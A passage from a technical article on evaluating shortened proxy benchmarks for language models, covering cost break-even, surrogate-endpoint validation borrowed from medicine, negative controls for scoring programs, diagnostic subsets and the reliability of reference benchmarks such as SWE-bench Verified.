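Adding the proxy reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 60% to 52% of the total, which is about 13% less error. Reporting only the proxy's correlation of 0.85 would hide how small this gain is. The comparison needs held-out models, as any fitted formula does, and neither Song and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report such a comparison for their proxies.

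Language models are another cheap baseline. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when given the real names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores, so its advantage could disappear for a model released after its training.

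### When construction pays

Careful selection is most likely to help when the budget allows very few items. In tests on held-out models by Kjorvezir and colleagues, Anchor Points ranked models slightly better than random subsets with about 11 questions (0.856 against 0.845), mainly because of GPQA, but worse when the subsets kept roughly a quarter of the questions (0.971 against 0.983). Yauney and colleagues found a larger advantage with ten items, but random sampling did as well by about 250.

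A constructed proxy also has an advantage when the reference items are expensive and its own items are cheap. Five dollars pays for four SWE-bench Verified tasks, which are too few to compare good models, or for several hundred of the questions that PACE uses.

The cost of building can cancel the saving if only a few models will use the proxy. By the prices that Song and colleagues list, running one model on all 19 cheap benchmarks costs up to about $890, or $12,500 for 14 models, if they all cost as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The target scores came from a public leaderboard, so they added nothing to the bill. The number of new models needed to recover the building cost is

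m = building cost / (cost of random subset − cost of proxy)

A team using PACE instead of a $210 random subset of SWE-bench Verified would need to evaluate about 60 new models to recover the initial cost of collecting answers. It would recover that cost sooner if it needed all four targets, because the same answers can be used for each. If the answers were already published, it would save money from the first model.

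The running cost may be higher than the one-dollar figure. Song and colleagues say that a new model answers only the selected questions, but their description of the global list uses the new model's scores on the whole pool. If the calculation needs all those scores, evaluating each new model would cost hundreds of dollars.

Those 60 models would also have to resemble the original 14, which is unlikely if they appear over several years. Song and colleagues recommend updating the source models periodically, and each addition costs up to another $890. A developer who tests dozens of similar versions within a few months is less likely to have this problem, but could also use a random sample with regression, which works well on similar models and needs no item selection. For a single evaluation of a few new models, a plain random subset is usually better value.

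## Can a proxy rank models correctly while measuring something else?

Strong language models tend to do well on almost every test, so a test of one skill can rank models in nearly the same order as a test of another. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out, scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems. A team could therefore use a mathematics test as a proxy for software repair and get good agreement on held-out models and fresh responses. But the team would learn little from it about a model whose developer had improved only its software skills.

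### Agreement through general ability

Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if scores are normally distributed, they put about 80% of model pairs in the same order. Among models with equal general ability, the correlation is 0 and the tests agree on only half of the pairs.

Differences in general ability alone could produce a rank correlation like PACE's average of 0.81, so a correlation of about 0.8 is weak evidence that a proxy measures the intended skill.

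One check is to correlate the proxy's scores with scores on benchmarks it isn't meant to replace. If a coding proxy correlates as strongly with a medical exam as with the coding benchmark, and the exam and the benchmark are equally reliable, its correlation with the coding benchmark doesn't show that it measures coding.

When proxy and reference scores agree because both reflect general ability, that agreement can fail in two ways. A developer may train a model for a skill that changes only one of the two scores. Or a developer may tune a model to the proxy, for example by training it on similar tasks or on the style of answer that the scoring program gives higher scores.

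### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome that matters takes years to observe, so they may use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement available sooner. For example, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examines whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for lasting disability at two years.

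A surrogate can correlate with an outcome without predicting how a treatment will affect that outcome. For example, patients with worse infections may have higher fevers, but a drug that only lowers the fever doesn't treat the infection.

Prentice gave an influential definition in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The multiple sclerosis study lists four conditions that researchers use to check this:

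1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true outcome.

For a benchmark, the treatment is a change to a model, such as extra training. The proxy score is the surrogate, and the reference score is the true outcome. The fourth condition requires two versions of a model with the same proxy score to have the same expected reference score, however the developer produced them. A mathematics test fails this condition if training on software raises a model's SWE-bench score but leaves its mathematics score unchanged.

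*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that the standard is also hard to verify in a single trial, mainly because of low statistical power. A small trial may find no significant remaining effect even if the surrogate misses most of the benefit.

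Meeting the conditions doesn't prove a causal link. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that these conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In AI evaluation, general ability is such a cause.

A treatment can improve a surrogate that has a positive effect on the outcome and still make the outcome worse, including in randomised trials (*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, 2016). For example, training an agent to check its work more thoroughly might raise its score on short tasks but make it run out of time on long ones.

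### Correlation between models and correlation between changes

Medical statisticians distinguish individual-level association, where patients with a better surrogate also tend to have a better outcome, from trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that a single trial can show individual-level association, but several trials are needed to show trial-level association. In a 2000 paper, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues described how to validate surrogates across several trials. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement*, people who decide which treatments to fund consider trial-level evidence the most important.

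Comparing finished models, as PACE and EvalBuilder do, resembles the individual-level test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the trial-level approach to offline evaluation of language-model systems. To use it on a proxy, we need pairs of model versions that differ by one known change, both tested on the proxy and the reference. Here are five invented changes to the same model, with a mathematics test as the proxy for a software benchmark.

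| Change | Effect on proxy | Effect on reference |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +10 | +9 |
| More time to reason | +6 | +5 |
| Training on software repositories | +1 | +8 |
| Training on mathematics | +8 | +1 |
| Training on tasks copied from the proxy's style | +12 | 0 |

The first two changes raise both scores, as we would expect if they improve general ability. With the other three, the scores do not move together, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.50. This mathematics test could rank finished models well and still be a poor guide to which training method improves software skills.

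This kind of test should include changes that target the reference skill, changes that target other skills, and at least one attempt to raise the proxy score without improving the model. The changes should have large effects, because a small proxy can't reliably detect a difference of 1 or 2 points. Heineman and colleagues use a similar structure to compare training data on small and large models.

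With enough changes, we can fit a line that predicts a change's effect on the reference from its effect on the proxy. If the predicted reference gain is 0.8 times the proxy gain, with a 95% prediction interval of ±4 points, the proxy gain must exceed 4/0.8 = 5 points before we can confidently predict any improvement on the reference. Burzykowski and Buyse named this minimum the surrogate threshold effect in 2006.

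### Negative controls

A negative control is an answer that should fail, such as an empty response, a repetition of the question or the correct solution to a different task. If it gets a high score, the scoring program is measuring something other than success.

Of the five proxies for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's ordered the most model pairs correctly, yet its scoring program gave high marks to fake solutions. Zhu and colleagues had made these as a negative control, combining the expected keywords for each task with a function that did nothing, some words about testing and irrelevant padding.

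Giving high scores to fake answers, meaning plausible but wrong ones, also shrinks the differences between models. Suppose fake answers score 0.7 on average and correct ones score 0.9. A model that solves a share p of the tasks and gives fake answers to the rest then scores 0.7 + 0.2p. Models that solve 50% and 80% of the tasks score 0.80 and 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, a fifth of its real size.

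Running answers known to be correct, called positive controls, through the scoring program can reveal whether it wrongly rejects them. This check would expose the error in some early drafts of Claude Opus 4.7's proxy, which expected the wrong output because they ignored that the JSON data format turns Python tuples into lists.

### Reading the scoring program

Controls detect only the faults that someone thinks to test for, so an evaluator should also read the code. For example, the code of Claude Opus 4.7's program for SWE-bench Verified stores the verdicts under model names. A model without a stored verdict kept its full score from the automatic tests.

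The builder had added these judgments to penalise some answers that passed the tests. Only source models could therefore lose points because of old answers. If the held-out models also score higher on SWE-bench Verified, this would help the proxy correctly rank them above the source models, regardless of what they answered. It may explain part of the proxy's good result on pairs of one held-out and one source model.

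Scoring the same answer under several model names would reveal whether a proxy's score depends on the name. GPT-5.4's program passed a test of this kind in the scores tested, but it failed the test with fake solutions, so an evaluator needs to run both.

The code also shows how many of a benchmark's tasks are scored meaningfully. At one stage, GLM-5.2's proxy for SWE-bench Verified had executable tests for only 30 of its 50 tasks and scored the rest on the structure of the answers. A language-model judge later gave full marks to an answer that failed the tests. EvalBuilder's automatic checks confirmed that the proxy had enough tasks and responses and produced a usable ranking, but not that each task had an appropriate scoring rule.

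### Does a short benchmark find the same weaknesses?

A subset that gives the right overall score can still hide a model's weaknesses, as the earlier example with coding and mathematics showed. Developers can use knowledge of these weaknesses to guide training. According to Liu and colleagues, OLMo 2's developers saw that the model was weak in mathematics and used a set of mathematics problems to guide their choice of further training data.

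Liu and colleagues used eight multilingual benchmarks, with 40 to 42 models each, to test whether short benchmarks preserve these findings. An automatic tagger sorted the questions into up to 35 groups by the ability they test. For each model, they used Spearman's correlation to compare the order of the group scores on the full benchmark and the short subset. They also counted how many of the model's three weakest groups the subset identified.

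The paper's own method, DiagAnchor, takes at least one question from each group when the budget allows. It divides the remaining questions among the groups in proportion to the square root of group size, so small groups get more than they would if the split were proportional to size. Within each group, it picks questions that represent different patterns of source-model answers.

For a question the new model hasn't answered, DiagAnchor averages the source models' scores, giving more weight to models that resemble the new one. It then adds the error it made on a similar question that the new model did answer. If the weighted averages are 0.5 for the unanswered question and 0.6 for the similar one, which the new model solved, the estimate is 0.5 + (1 − 0.6) = 0.9.

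These are the average results on held-out models with 10% of the questions. The profile correlation covers only groups for which every method gave an estimate.

| Method | Correlation of model rankings | Mean absolute error | Profile correlation | Weakest groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.3 points | 0.49 | 41% |
| Random within groups | 0.93 | 1.6 points | 0.66 | 57% |
| Anchor Points | 0.93 | 1.9 points | 0.74 | 63% |
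| *tinyBenchmarks* | 0.96 | 1.3 points | 0.77 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 1.7 points | 0.83 | 72% |

Random subsets ranked the models about as well as DiagAnchor but missed more than half of the weakest groups. One reason is that a subset may include very few questions from a group. The smaller of the two dialogue benchmarks has 895 questions in 28 groups, so a 10% subset has only about three per group.

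The share of weaknesses that DiagAnchor found rose to 75% when every group had equal weight in the allocation, and fell to 65% when questions were allocated in proportion to group size. With 1% of the questions, DiagAnchor found 60% of the weaknesses, slightly less than Anchor Points (61%). With 10% of the questions, it beat the best other method by 4.8 percentage points on the ten newest models, compared with 9.0 under random splits.

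Some of these weaknesses are probably common to most models. Anchor Points found 61% of the weakest groups with 1% of the questions and only 63% with 10%, which suggests that much of its information came from the source models. The study doesn't include a baseline that predicts the source models' average profile for every new model, so we can't tell how well DiagAnchor finds weaknesses peculiar to one model.

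The reference findings are also uncertain. In the 895-question benchmark, the full groups average 32 questions, so a group score near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. A different set of questions could easily change which three groups are weakest. The tagger also makes mistakes. Its labels match a human annotator's on 87.5% of familiar kinds of questions and 80% of unfamiliar ones.

### Is the reference worth reproducing?

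High fidelity to a reference evaluation has little value if that evaluation is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

These faults can reinforce each other. If a test rejects every valid fix except the original programmers', a model that has memorized that fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently. A subset of SWE-bench Verified would keep this advantage, while a proxy made of new tasks might remove it. The new proxy would then agree less with the reference but could measure software skills better.

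A benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions can also make its ranking misleading. Suppose model A leads by 5 points on easy questions and model B leads by 10 on hard ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, A leads overall by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, B leads by 2.5.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, tested whether a more even mix of easy and hard questions helps. They used 12 models' answers to estimate the difficulty of each question in eight mathematics benchmarks. From each benchmark, they kept questions spread as evenly as possible from easy to hard, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on those questions and their average scores on the other seven benchmarks.

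| Benchmark | All questions | Random subset of the same size | Even mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva-Math | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.790 |
| Gaokao2023en | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| Average of all eight | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.930 |

The random subsets show that using fewer questions doesn't explain the improvement. But three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve on this measure, and Minerva-Math alone accounts for about 60% of the average gain. On Minerva-Math, the number of model pairs ranked in the same order as on the other seven benchmarks rose from 48 to 55 out of 66.

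The same 12 models supplied the difficulty estimates and the rankings, so the study doesn't show that the method works for new models. Agreement with other benchmarks also doesn't prove quality, because the removed questions may have tested something the other benchmarks neglect. In that case, removing them would make Minerva-Math a better measure of general mathematical ability but a worse measure of its own subject.

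Comparing a proxy's scores with users' preferences can help answer this question. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, shortened a collection of about 16,000 test items for models that process speech. With 50 items, scores from their best method had an average correlation of 0.934 with the full scores of held-out models, compared with 0.856 for random samples. They then collected 776 ratings from people who had each talked with one of seven models for ten minutes.

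Scores on the full collection had a correlation of only 0.85 with users' overall satisfaction, and scores on a 200-item subset correlated equally well. Qwen3-Omni scored higher than a GPT-4o-mini system on the benchmark (0.575 against 0.498), but users rated the GPT-4o-mini system higher (4.51 against 4.21 out of 6). A subset that reproduced the benchmark's scores exactly would also rank these two systems in the opposite order from users.

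One reason may be that the benchmarks mostly tested whether answers were correct and included little about how a conversation felt. Among 621 cases of dissatisfaction in the ratings, 43% involved robotic or unnatural speech, but only 9% involved poor speech recognition.

With only seven models, however, the correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.98, so the limit on agreement is very uncertain.

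Gan and colleagues next trained a regression to predict satisfaction from the answers to selected items. With 100 items, the correlation between its predictions and the ratings reached 0.978, but most of those predictions were for models used to fit the regression. In a fairer test, they fitted it on five models and used it to predict users' preference between the other two.

| Items | Original scores | Regression on user ratings |
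|---|---|---|
| 100 selected items | 83% of pairs correct | 88% |
| 100 random items | 83% | 76% |
| Full collection | 81% | 86% |

The regression improved the results for the selected items but worsened them for the random ones. For the full collection, the improvement from 81% to 86% amounts to one pair out of 21. The result is promising, but relying on such a formula to predict user satisfaction would require ratings of more models.
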